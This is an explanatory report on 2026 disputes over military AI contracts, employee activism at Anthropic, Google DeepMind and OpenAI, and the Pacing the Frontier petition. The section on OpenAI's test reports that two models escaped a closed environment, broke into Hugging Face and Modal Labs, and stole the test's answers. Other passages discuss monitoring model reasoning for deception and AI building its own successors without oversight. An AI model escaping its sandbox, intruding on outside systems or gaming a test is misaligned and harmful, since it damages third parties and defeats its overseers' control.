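The Pentagon argued that an elected government, not a vendor, should decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool. Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people would determine the military's future, "not unelected tech executives". Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had made a similar argument in 2018 to explain why a company should choose to sell to the military, whereas Hegseth used it to tell a company that it had to accept the Pentagon's terms.

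Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said that Anthropic's leaders had proposed at a December meeting that the Pentagon call them whenever it needed an exception to a red line. Officials also worried that an officer in the middle of an operation might not have time to call. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, took a more moderate position for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. Thayer accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses.

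This argument is serious because voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, and people who like Anthropic's red lines might not want a company with worse values to have the same power. The argument is weaker when nobody outside the government can check what the government considers lawful. Much military and intelligence work is secret, and Congress has not updated the law to deal with AI surveillance. The argument also gives the Pentagon a good reason to switch to another supplier, which Amodei had offered to help with, but not a reason to stop unrelated companies from dealing with Anthropic.

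### Two courts and two rulings

The 2010 law that Hegseth first relied on defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Hegseth formally applied the label to Anthropic on 3 March under that law and a 2018 procurement security law. Challenges under the two laws go to different courts, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo by Michael, who had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. By August the government had largely abandoned that claim, because Anthropic had no access to deployed models. Michael had also emailed Amodei the day after the label took effect to say "we are very close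 here" on a contract. Lin concluded that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them, which violated the First Amendment. She struck down Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the label under the 2010 law, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

The federal appeals court in Washington took a different view of the 2018 law. In April it refused to suspend the label while it considered the case, partly because the United States was at war. On 25 September it upheld the label by two votes to one. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority rejected the claim of retaliation and took seriously the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model might shut down during an operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the court's finding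 that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a security risk if the department or its contractors kept using Claude.

The Pentagon could therefore keep Claude out of its own systems, but the San Francisco ruling stopped it from cutting Anthropic off from the rest of the government and the economy. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. It argued that the decision exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

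Anthropic's refusal limited what the military could do with Claude, but other companies were ready to supply the same service. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reports that by June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI as replacements. Anthropic says the label that followed its refusal cost it billions of dollars in lost business, which leaders of other labs would have noticed. Despite the dispute, the National Security Agency and NASA were reportedly using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, from April.

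### Staff at rival labs respond

The Pentagon was negotiating with OpenAI and Google while it threatened Anthropic. If either company accepted the Pentagon's terms, Anthropic's refusal would harm the military much less. If all three refused, the Pentagon would have to compromise or rely on weaker suppliers.

Google's AI staff first petitioned Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, who had already spoken up for Anthropic's position. They asked him to "do everything in your power to stop any deal" that crossed the two red lines, according to Firstpost's *Amid Anthropic–Pentagon clash, Google employees urges company to steer clear*. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports more than 100 signers. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who organised the petition, says it reached about 250 within a day or two.

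Staff at Google and OpenAI also signed a public letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". The signers wanted the leaders of both companies to keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight. They accused the Pentagon of playing the labs against each other, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand." The organisers, who said they had no ties to any AI company or political group, checked that signers were employees but let them stay anonymous.

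By 5:30 p.m. Pacific time on 26 February, more than 160 people from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI had signed the letter, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* then reported over 450 signers, of whom almost 400 worked at Google and about half gave their names. On 28 February the letter had 573 signers from Google and 93 from OpenAI, according to *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026). The total later approached a thousand, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

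The signers were a small share of each workforce. Google's 573 signers were about 0.3% of the nearly 200,000 people its parent company employed, compared with roughly 6% for the letter against Project Maven in 2018. OpenAI had fewer than 10,000 staff, and its signers were probably a little over 1% of them. But employees of competing labs were now making the same demand together, which addressed a weakness of the earlier protests. Managers have a weaker excuse for taking a contract, that a rival will take it otherwise, when the rival's staff are also objecting. But the letter could not make either company's leaders trust the other's, and its signers had not threatened to stop work if either company gave in.

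Organisers at Amazon, Google and Microsoft also wrote a joint letter, which took the campaign beyond the labs to the large cloud companies. Microsoft later filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. But Nolan reports that by May, Microsoft and Amazon had agreed to terms similar to those Anthropic had refused.

More than 30 OpenAI and Google employees, including Dean, then signed a brief supporting Anthropic in court, as Nolan (2026) reported on 10 March in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*. They signed in a personal capacity and argued, as experts who worked for Anthropic's competitors, that its technical and policy concerns were legitimate. The brief may have helped to show that the red lines were not just one company's marketing. But it was one of many briefs, and the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department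 of War* also lists ones from retired military officers, 149 former judges and the main technology trade associations. Lin based her ruling largely on the government's own words and emails, so Anthropic might well have won in her court without the employees' support.

### OpenAI signs and then amends

On the morning of 27 February, Altman said in a television interview that the Pentagon should not be threatening AI companies with the Defense Production Act. TechCrunch reported in *Employees at Google and OpenAI support Anthropic’s Pentagon stand in open letter* that a spokesperson had confirmed that OpenAI shared Anthropic's red lines. Huamani (2026) reported in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic.

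OpenAI accepted the "all lawful use" language but said its contract still protected the two red lines. Amodei told Anthropic's staff in a memo that the promised safeguards were "safety theater". He had an obvious interest in saying so, but some outside analysts also found wide loopholes in the wording.

The deal caused dissent inside OpenAI, and at least one senior employee resigned. Two of the company's researchers criticised it publicly, according to WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter*. Customers boycotted ChatGPT. Altman apologised for the deal, which he called "sloppy and opportunistic", and promised to renegotiate parts of it.

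As lawyers understood the contract that May, its clearest protection concerned surveillance. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Nolan that OpenAI seemed to have a contractual guarantee against "certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance". He cautioned that the company had published only part of the contract, and that other clauses might undermine the guarantee. Outsiders also cannot tell from the published part exactly which words the renegotiation added. The guarantee did not cover autonomous weapons, and OpenAI had still agreed to lawful use as the general rule.

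The staff deserve some credit for the amendment, but customers probably do too. OpenAI signed the contract while 93 of its employees were publicly asking it not to, and amended it only when paying ChatGPT customers became angry too. The amended contract was slightly more cautious than the original, but still much less cautious than the refusal the letter's signers had wanted.

### Google's classified contract

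Google took two months longer to sign, and its staff may have caused some of the delay. The New York Times reported in March that some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google because it had given up Project Maven after protests, and that the court brief had revived their worries. One former official said the Pentagon officials feared Google might agree to broad use and then back out again. If so, the Maven protest still made Google a less attractive supplier eight years later, though the military could use other companies' models in the meantime.

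In April, as word spread that a deal was close, Google employees wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking the company to refuse all classified work. They demanded more than the February signers because Google could not see how the military would use its models on secret networks. Common Dreams quotes their warning that misuse of technology they were helping to build was already causing deaths and putting civil liberties at risk. The letter had about 560 signatures at first and over 600 later, and in early May a DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the total was around a thousand.

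Google signed the contract anyway, and the news came out on 27 April. The company did not announce the deal to its staff, and the DeepMind researcher said many still didn't know about it a week later. Managers circulated a memo that said Google "proudly" works with the military but did not explicitly mention the deal.

The contract addresses domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without proper human control only by stating that Google's AI "is not intended for" and "should not be used for" them. Legal experts told Nolan that these phrases create no enforceable duty. "Should not" reads more like advice than "shall not", which a court can enforce. Bullock found Google's terms weaker than OpenAI's in two ways. Google had no contractual guarantee against surveillance, and it had to adjust or remove safety filters that blocked lawful government uses. The published part of OpenAI's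 contract did not include the filter requirement. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Future of Intelligence, considered Google's agreement "strictly weaker" on the available evidence.

The requirement to remove filters matters for both meanings of AI safety, because it takes away a limit on how people use the model and could also make the model harder to supervise. Turner pointed out that labs try to catch deceptive behaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes as it works. Google's engineers presumably could not do that on an isolated military network, and Turner doubted that the military would have people trained to do it. This is partly a guess about how the Pentagon will run the system, but it shows how a dispute that began over surveillance and weapons could affect the risk of losing control of AI.

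The April signers won no known change to the contract. Layoffs and tighter control of internal channels had weakened Google's staff since 2018, but Google's leaders also had more to fear from the government than in 2018. When they gave up Maven, they lost a customer and were attacked in some speeches. In 2026 they had just seen the administration try to bar a competitor from all business with military contractors. They could also point out that nearly every other large supplier had accepted the clause. Google stopped bidding for a separate drone contract, apparently after an ethics review, so its managers had not given up every limit.

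The Next Web quotes the letter's organisers promising to keep going until Google "draws clear, enforceable lines". By then, DeepMind staff in London had begun looking to a union as a stronger form of pressure.

### One indispensable person

In January, immigration officers shot dead two people in Minneapolis, Renée Good and Alex Pretti. Alex Turner learnt that Google sold cloud services to the agencies involved and began a campaign against those sales. The campaign soon became an attempt to stop the Pentagon contract.

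Turner assumed that Google had prepared for petitions, sit-ins and strikes, and that Pichai would not care much if 100 research engineers resigned. A few stars drive progress at an AI lab, so ten of them might have more leverage than 100 engineers. Turner eventually settled on one, Jeff Dean, who was Google's thirtieth employee and helped lead the work on Gemini, its main AI model. In 2018 Dean had signed a pledge not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, so Turner could ask Dean to keep a promise rather than take up a new cause.

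Another reason to avoid relying on a group was that if several senior people threatened to leave, Pichai could offer some of them large bonuses to stay. Once a few accepted, the others would doubt that resigning could achieve anything. The OpenAI revolt of 2023 avoided this problem because nearly everyone signed in public and Microsoft had offered them all jobs. Turner had neither advantage, but a single person whose departure would badly damage Gemini could make a credible threat without coordinating with anyone.

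The petition to Dean was meant to give moral support to such a threat. Turner posted about the Pentagon's demands on an internal DeepMind channel. More than 125 people reacted with a heart, and Turner then privately asked them to sign the petition. Turner also encouraged Dean to join the court brief and recruited eight of its 18 signers from DeepMind.

Dean would need something specific to demand, so Turner used holiday time to write a 25-page proposal. It set out contract language on autonomous targeting and on using AI to profile people, and it proposed a seven-member review body to advise on contracts. The chief scientist would appoint the members, two of them from the cloud division. The body could delay a contract by at most ten days, but if Pichai overruled it, a yearly report to all AI staff would include his decision. Turner wanted to make it hard for managers to weaken the body quietly,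 as they had weakened the AI principles.

The plan failed at its most important point. Over lunch on 17 March, Turner suggested that Dean lead the review body, but Dean did not take up the idea. Two weeks later Turner sent the proposal to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, who passed it to two senior policy staff. Junior colleagues reviewed it and said an answer would take months. Turner's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* ends the story with a late-night group chat message saying that Google had signed. Turner left on 9 June without another job.

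Other sources confirm that the petition, the brief and the contract existed. Turner is the only witness cited for most of the rest, including the lunch, the handling of the proposal, and assurances from senior managers that Google would never sign. Turner is also the only witness cited for the claim that Stuart Russell, a prominent opponent of autonomous weapons, agreed at a Paris conference to seek a statement from the organisation he leads and promised a poll of its members that never took place. Turner believes that Dean never threatened to resign, but infers this from the fact that the contract has no binding terms, and Dean could have made a threat that failed.

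The strategy made sense, but it included no backup plan if Dean declined. Turner did not speak to the press during the campaign, hoping to change the company from inside and be fair to people like Dean. This meant going without the press attention that had helped the Maven protesters. Even a successful threat would have had a limited effect on the Pentagon. Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected the proposed contract and that xAI would still have supplied its models. The best realistic outcome was for Google to walk away, which would have left Anthropic less isolated and might have encouraged others to hold out.

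Turner now thinks society should not depend on ethical people standing firm, and recommends binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually legislation. Anthropic's refusal shows that executives sometimes do stand firm, but the company's red lines were in a contract, and the Pentagon could still replace Anthropic.

Dean had left Google by 5 August. Turner welcomed the departure as consistent with the 2018 pledge but acknowledged that no public evidence linked it to the Pentagon contract. Even if the contract was the reason, Dean left more than three months after Google signed it, too late for the threat of resignation to stop the deal.

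## The union drive and the contract dispute at Google DeepMind

While Alex Turner tried to stop Google's Pentagon contract by winning over one senior scientist, other staff at Google DeepMind in London were trying to form a recognised union. Managers can ignore a petition, but they must by law negotiate with a union once the state has ordered them to recognise it. No frontier lab had a recognised union at the time, and DeepMind still had none at the start of December 2026. Its staff had more success that autumn against a contract term that barred them for life from criticising the company.

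### How a British union wins recognition

A union first asks the employer in writing to recognise it for a defined group of workers, called the bargaining unit. The employer has 10 working days to answer. If it offers to negotiate, the two sides get another 20 working days to reach an agreement, often with help from Acas, the public conciliation service. If they still disagree, the union can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, a public body that can impose recognition on any employer with more than 20 workers.

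The committee accepts an application only if at least 10% of the bargaining unit already belong to the union. If most of the unit are members, it can order recognition without a vote. Otherwise it usually holds a ballot. To win the ballot, the union used to need a majority of the votes cast and the support of at least 40% of the whole unit, but the Employment Rights Act 2025 removed the 40% rule. If 600 people voted in a unit of 1,200, the union could now win recognition with 301 votes instead of the 480 required under the old rule.

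The two sides can also disagree over who belongs in the unit. Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026) describes one such case, involving British staff of the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia. They belong to United Tech and Allied Workers, the same branch of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) as the DeepMind organisers. The union and the employer could not agree on the representation of managers, so the committee scheduled a hearing for 29 October and expected to decide by 20 November. A similar dispute could arise at DeepMind, since many senior researchers also run teams.

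An employer that has to recognise a union must negotiate over pay, hours and holiday, but it doesn't have to agree to anything and can refuse to discuss other subjects.

### The request and Google's refusal

The drive began at least a year before the formal request. In April 2025, two months after Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance, the Financial Times reported that about 300 DeepMind staff in London had sought to join the CWU.

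Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who later joined the union effort, returned from maternity leave that August and asked to discuss Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with Israel, in a team meeting. A senior manager refused. She then shared news articles on internal channels, but she said in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) that the company deleted any that contained the word "genocide", under a rule against "aggressive language".

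In spring 2026, at about the time Google signed its Pentagon contract, CWU members at DeepMind voted 98% in favour of seeking recognition. Nolan (2026) explained in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* that only union members took part, while the proposed bargaining unit covered about 1,000 people. Some headlines were therefore misleading when they reported that DeepMind's staff had voted to unionise. The union did not give the number of voters in a later statement, so the result is little evidence of what the other staff wanted.

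On 5 May the CWU and a second union, Unite, asked Google to recognise them jointly. Google replied on 19 May, the last of the 10 working days it had to respond. A spokesperson quoted in Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) said the company had declined to "bargain collectively on pay, hours and holiday" but had offered to meet through Acas. The CWU welcomed the offer and said it expected the talks to lead to a ballot of all the staff within months, according to the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026).

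Staff were still waiting for that ballot on 1 December, when Steinhorn (2026) published *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*. The unit had grown to about 1,200 people, and the union needed only a majority of the votes cast. Two anonymous organisers hoped that more than half the office would vote. They said that managers had first argued that unions were undemocratic, but had since become "timid" about opposing the drive. But the organisers have an incentive to describe their opponents as weak, and Google had still not agreed to recognise the union.

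Unions recently gained a legal right to enter workplaces, which may help with recruitment. In November, after that change, Google agreed to let a third union, Prospect, recruit at its British offices (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*). Prospect was not part of the joint request, so its arrival could bring in people who have never considered joining a union, or it could divide those who have.

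### Demands that the law does not cover

The organisers want Google to stop the American and Israeli militaries from using its AI and to restore its old pledge on weapons and surveillance. They also want an independent ethics body and the right for individual employees to refuse projects on moral grounds.

Google has not publicly accepted any of these demands. In May it said it valued "constructive dialogue with employees" and wanted a positive workplace. A DeepMind employee quoted in Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* said managers had repeatedly told staff that their work was used only for administrative purposes. The employee argued that even administrative help made what they called Israel's genocide "cheaper, faster and more efficient".

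The organisers told Steinhorn that by December managers were arguing that staff could negotiate over hours and holiday pay but not over which contracts the company took. The managers were broadly right about what the law would require. The union could win its ballot and gain recognition but still have no power to make Google discuss contracts with the Pentagon. It would be in much the same position as American tech workers who protest about a product.

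The right to refuse projects is the most likely to end up in a negotiated agreement, because it concerns what an employer can require of its staff. Like the transfers Microsoft offered in 2018, it would let employees avoid work they object to without necessarily stopping that work. An independent ethics body could do more if it had the power to block contracts, but managers would have to give up much more control.

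Recognition could still help indirectly. Elected representatives would meet managers regularly, and a union that had won better pay might recruit enough members to press for other things. The Alphabet Workers Union, which has no company-wide recognition in the United States, has never had that opportunity. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that staff might regain leverage through a place in ethics reviews, in decisions about deployment, "or even on the Alphabet board". The organisers of the 2018 walkout had also asked for a board seat.

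### The research strike

In May the CWU said that the wider campaign would include research strikes, in which staff would hold back major improvements to products such as Gemini. For example, a researcher might keep fixing faults and reviewing colleagues' code but set aside a promising new training method. Computer Weekly reported more cautiously that DeepMind staff around the world were considering such strikes.

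No research strike is publicly known. The closest was a protest by Liguori alone. According to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026), she used sick leave and holiday to stop working the day after news of the Pentagon contract broke. Her project was about routing electricity efficiently through power grids, so her absence did not slow work on Gemini.

British law would make a research strike risky. Strikers have legal protection only if a union has held a proper ballot and the dispute is mainly about matters such as their terms and conditions. In *BBC v Hearn* (1977), broadcasting staff threatened to stop the BBC from transmitting a football final to apartheid South Africa. The Court of Appeal ruled that this was not a trade dispute and blocked the action. One judge, Lord Denning, suggested that the court might have ruled differently if the staff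 had first demanded a contract term excusing them from such broadcasts.

DeepMind's organisers have demanded a right to refuse projects, which would be a term of employment. A strike for that right would be easier to defend than one to end the Israeli army's access to the company's technology. But judges have warned that a union cannot turn a political dispute into an industrial one just by asking for a suitable clause in the contract. A court would probably look at the campaign's other demands as well.

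Strikers could also lose more pay than they expected. In 1989 the Court of Appeal held that a London council owed no pay to an employee who had done most of his job but refused to answer councillors' enquiries, because the council had warned that it would not accept partial work. Google could give a similar warning. American colleagues who joined in would be at even greater risk, since US labour law does not generally protect people who refuse part of their work while staying on the job.

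The practical problems are just as serious. Nobody can predict which experiment will greatly improve a model, so strikers would have to guess what to withhold. Research often goes slowly anyway, so managers might not notice the strike for months. Strikers who announced what they were doing would be easy to identify. DeepMind also has about a dozen offices in North America and Europe, and researchers there could take over some of the work.

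Liguori told Steinhorn that labs "cannot afford strikes" because systems such as Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT need continuous maintenance, but added that she was not saying a strike was close. The need for maintenance is an argument for a full strike, since maintenance would continue during a research strike.

The staff have another kind of leverage. DeepMind's managers worry about losing people, and the lab has not had layoffs in years, according to Steinhorn. A research strike might therefore work best as a warning that the participants were ready to leave. The organisers also think they should act soon, before the company can claim that AI can replace them.

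### Staff at Meta

The CWU's tech branch began a second drive in spring 2026, among British staff at Meta. In a statement quoted in the TUC's *Workers and Machines*, the organisers complained that the company had "signalled its intention to care about us less and less". They hoped to speak up for each other, for Meta's users and for the company's long-term success.

Their statement was mainly about how the company treated its staff and contained no demand about military customers or the safety of models, so it fits better with what British law requires an employer to discuss. At about the same time, flyers in Meta's American offices urged staff to sign a petition against a plan to record their mouse movements and use the data to train AI agents. A dispute like that concerns both working conditions and the way a company builds AI, so it might help a union move from the first issue to the second.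 However, it is still very different from what the DeepMind campaign seeks, and Meta's British staff are not known to have won recognition.

### A lifetime ban on criticism

Liguori officially resigned on 20 October 2026 and published a letter urging her colleagues to "stay human". She was one of two DeepMind researchers who left that month over military work, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). She knowingly broke a non-disparagement clause in her contract by speaking to the BBC and other outlets.

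The clause barred her from publicly criticising Google during her employment and for the rest of her life. OpenAI had presented its old clause to people as they left, but DeepMind put the restriction in the employment contract. Many staff had therefore accepted it when they joined, and had either forgotten it or never noticed it. Liguori told Steinhorn that she had found no other frontier lab with such a restrictive clause.

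Her resignation led colleagues in Britain to check their own contracts, and some found the same restriction. Dozens of them joined an internal discussion, where some compared the restriction to George Orwell's *1984*, according to *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026). One employee argued that even if Google could not enforce the clause, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people". The number of staff subject to the clause is not public.

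The clause matters to people with very different worries about AI. Liguori opposed Google's military contracts, and told Ette Media that AI is most dangerous when it works as designed, not when it escapes human control (*'Public still unaware of Google’s complicity'*, 2026). The clause could also silence a researcher who thought Gemini was becoming hard to control. Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher, linked the two concerns the day after Liguori resigned, writing that staff were "scared to speak out about AI safety and its uses in warfare".

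Google responded within about two weeks. An executive told British staff the company would not enforce the ban against people who had left. A spokesperson said Google had recently removed the part of its standard contract that extended the ban beyond employment, as Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) reported. The company also said staff could raise safety concerns through internal channels.

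The new contracts let people criticise Google in public only after they leave, so current staff, including new hires, cannot. Anyone who joined before the change still has the old clause in a signed contract. Staff want Google to delete the clause, because a verbal assurance leaves them unsure what they can safely say, according to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026). They would have to trust future executives to keep a promise that contradicts the written contract. OpenAI went further in 2024, when it formally released most of its former staff from their clauses.

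British whistleblowing law gives DeepMind's workers some protection. A contract cannot stop them from making a protected disclosure, which can include reporting a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to health or safety. The conditions are stricter for disclosures to the press. An engineer who revealed that a model could help someone make a weapon might be protected, but an employee who disclosed a lawful military contract only because they thought it was wrong probably would not be.

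Publicity seems to have been the main reason Google gave way, as it was at OpenAI. Breese credits Liguori with helping to force the change, and the timing of the executive's assurance supports this. Her role in the new terms for recruits is less clear, because Google did not say exactly when it introduced them. By 1 December, according to Steinhorn, the company was also considering amending existing contracts, which would meet the staff's main remaining demand.

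## The Pacing the Frontier petition of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of competing AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a petition asking the US government to help develop ways of slowing AI down. Pacing means deliberately controlling the speed of frontier AI development across companies and countries. The signatories feared that people might lose control of the technology, whoever was using it. One of them, Sofia Liguori, resigned from Google DeepMind three months later over a different concern, the company's military work.

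### The escape from OpenAI's test

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they were the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills, and they used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet and then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. They also got into a second company, Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Hugging Face had contained the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement days before OpenAI realised that its own test was responsible.

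Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training. The petition came out a week later, and the breach probably explains much of its support.

Calls to pace AI development predated the petition. In June, Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. It disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its code, and warned that AI might soon build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. They worry that each generation of AI could produce the next faster than people can check it, so a flaw in one system's goals might pass to its successors unnoticed. In mid-July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also proposed an international standards body for new models.

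### What the signers asked for

The signers wrote that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. They said society might need "the option to buy time", but that competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down first, and nobody had the tools to slow everyone down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

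The signers did not ask any company to slow down yet. They also did not specify what the tools would be, what would trigger a slowdown or who would enforce it. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signers, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but wanted to be able to have one later.

Some outside experts suggested a deal like those for nuclear weapons, in which each side accepts limits and can check that the other is complying. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who signed the petition, welcomed a think tank's early proposals for preparing for automated AI research. In his newsletter, *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026), he compared such proposals, which would let the industry slow down in a crisis, to adding pedals and sensors to a car.

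The US government could already delay some AI products. That summer, export controls had led Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and officials had made OpenAI release GPT-5.6 in stages. But release limits don't stop a lab from using an unreleased model to build the next one, and they don't cover models never meant for the public, such as the prototype that attacked Hugging Face. The petition was about the speed of research inside the labs, which is much harder for outsiders to see.

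### Who signed

The petition had 1,134 signatures on its first day and soon reached 1,171. By 2 August it had 1,324, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Signers had to prove where they worked, with a company email address or a document such as a staff badge, as Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026) explained.

On the petition's first day, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list of signers in *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 533 signers from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and a few from smaller labs. Huxiu estimated that about a quarter of Anthropic's staff had signed. The Google signers made up about 0.1% of the workforce of Alphabet, Google's parent company, but most Alphabet employees do not develop frontier models.

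The petition had only a third as many signers from Google as "We Will Not Be Divided", the letter against the Pentagon's terms, had at the end of February, but more than three times as many from OpenAI. OpenAI's staff may have cared more about losing control of AI than about military customers, especially after their own models had escaped. Signing a petition their employer liked was probably also easier than signing one against a contract it was negotiating.

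The petition attracted more senior people than any earlier protest about AI. Signers included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and several of the company's other founders; Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta; and Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. SmarterX lists Ilya Sutskever, now chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, among the later signers. Jasmine Wang, a less senior signer, had helped popularise the term "pacing". OpenAI dismissed her that October.

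### Why no lab wants to slow down alone

The signers were describing what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The invented scores below illustrate this for two labs. Each score combines a lab's commercial success and its share of the danger, and a higher score is better for the lab.

| | Lab B slows down | Lab B races |
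|---|---|---|
| **Lab A slows down** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **Lab A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If Lab B slows down, Lab A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If Lab B races, Lab A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing down. Lab A therefore does better by racing whatever Lab B does, and Lab B is in the same position. So both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both slowed down.

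An enforced agreement can change this. Suppose the labs agree to slow down, and a regulator takes 2 points from any lab that races anyway. Racing now earns a lab 2 instead of 4 if its rival slows down, and minus 1 instead of 1 if its rival races, so slowing down becomes the better choice in both cases. But the regulator has to catch more than half of all cheats, because at half the expected penalty is 1 point, which exactly cancels the advantage of racing. Because enforcement depends on detection, the signers wanted technical tools as well as rules.

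Some labs may face an easier problem. If a lab's leaders seriously fear losing control of AI, they might value racing ahead of a slower rival at only 2, because their own model could still cause a disaster. They would then slow down if they trusted the other lab to do the same, and race only if they expected it to race. A public statement can help in this case even without a regulator. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote in a comment on the petition that it "helps establish common knowledge" that labs may need to coordinate. Leaders at each lab could now see that senior people at the others shared their worry, though not whether those people would keep a promise.

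Labs also have a legal reason to involve the government, because rivals can be penalized under competition law for agreeing among themselves to hold back their products. Anthropic later called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing", where "lawful" probably refers to competition law.

### The 2023 letter for a six-month pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Most signatories worked outside the leading labs. As Huxiu points out, no lab stopped, and Musk later founded a new one, xAI.

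The 2023 signers asked other people to make an immediate and expensive sacrifice, and no lab could be sure that its rivals would make it too. The 2026 signers worked for the companies concerned, and their warning is more credible because they know the technology and many of them profit from it. They asked the government for preparations that would cost those companies very little at first, which makes the companies' friendlier response less impressive. By December 2026, neither letter had led to a coordinated slowdown.

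### Two companies in favour and Zuckerberg against

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the petition within a day. OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to work "led by the U.S. government, alongside other labs", according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Anthropic said it was glad that people across the field agreed on the need for such tools, "including the ability to slow it". Meta declined to comment, and Google did not immediately respond.

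Altman told reporters on 29 July that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. The petition was therefore a project of both the company and its staff, at least at OpenAI. Four days before the petition came out, a group of technology companies published a letter defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI also signed that letter. Support for open weights is hard to combine with support for pacing, because a lab cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already copied.

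On the day the petition launched, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejected the thinking behind it in a Wall Street Journal article, although his chief scientist, Zhao, had signed the petition. Zuckerberg argued that it "seems dangerous" to believe that AI is safe only if a few people control it, as quoted in Fox Business' *Zuckerberg predicts more jobs and entrepreneurship if superintelligence is widely distributed*. He probably wrote the article before he had seen the petition.

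Zuckerberg developed the argument on 10 August in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He wrote that people and institutions with powerful AI would keep each other in check, as competing interests do in a democracy. He also warned that any policy that slowed American releases "even by a month" could let foreign labs race ahead. Platformer observed that his proposals matched Meta's commercial interests.

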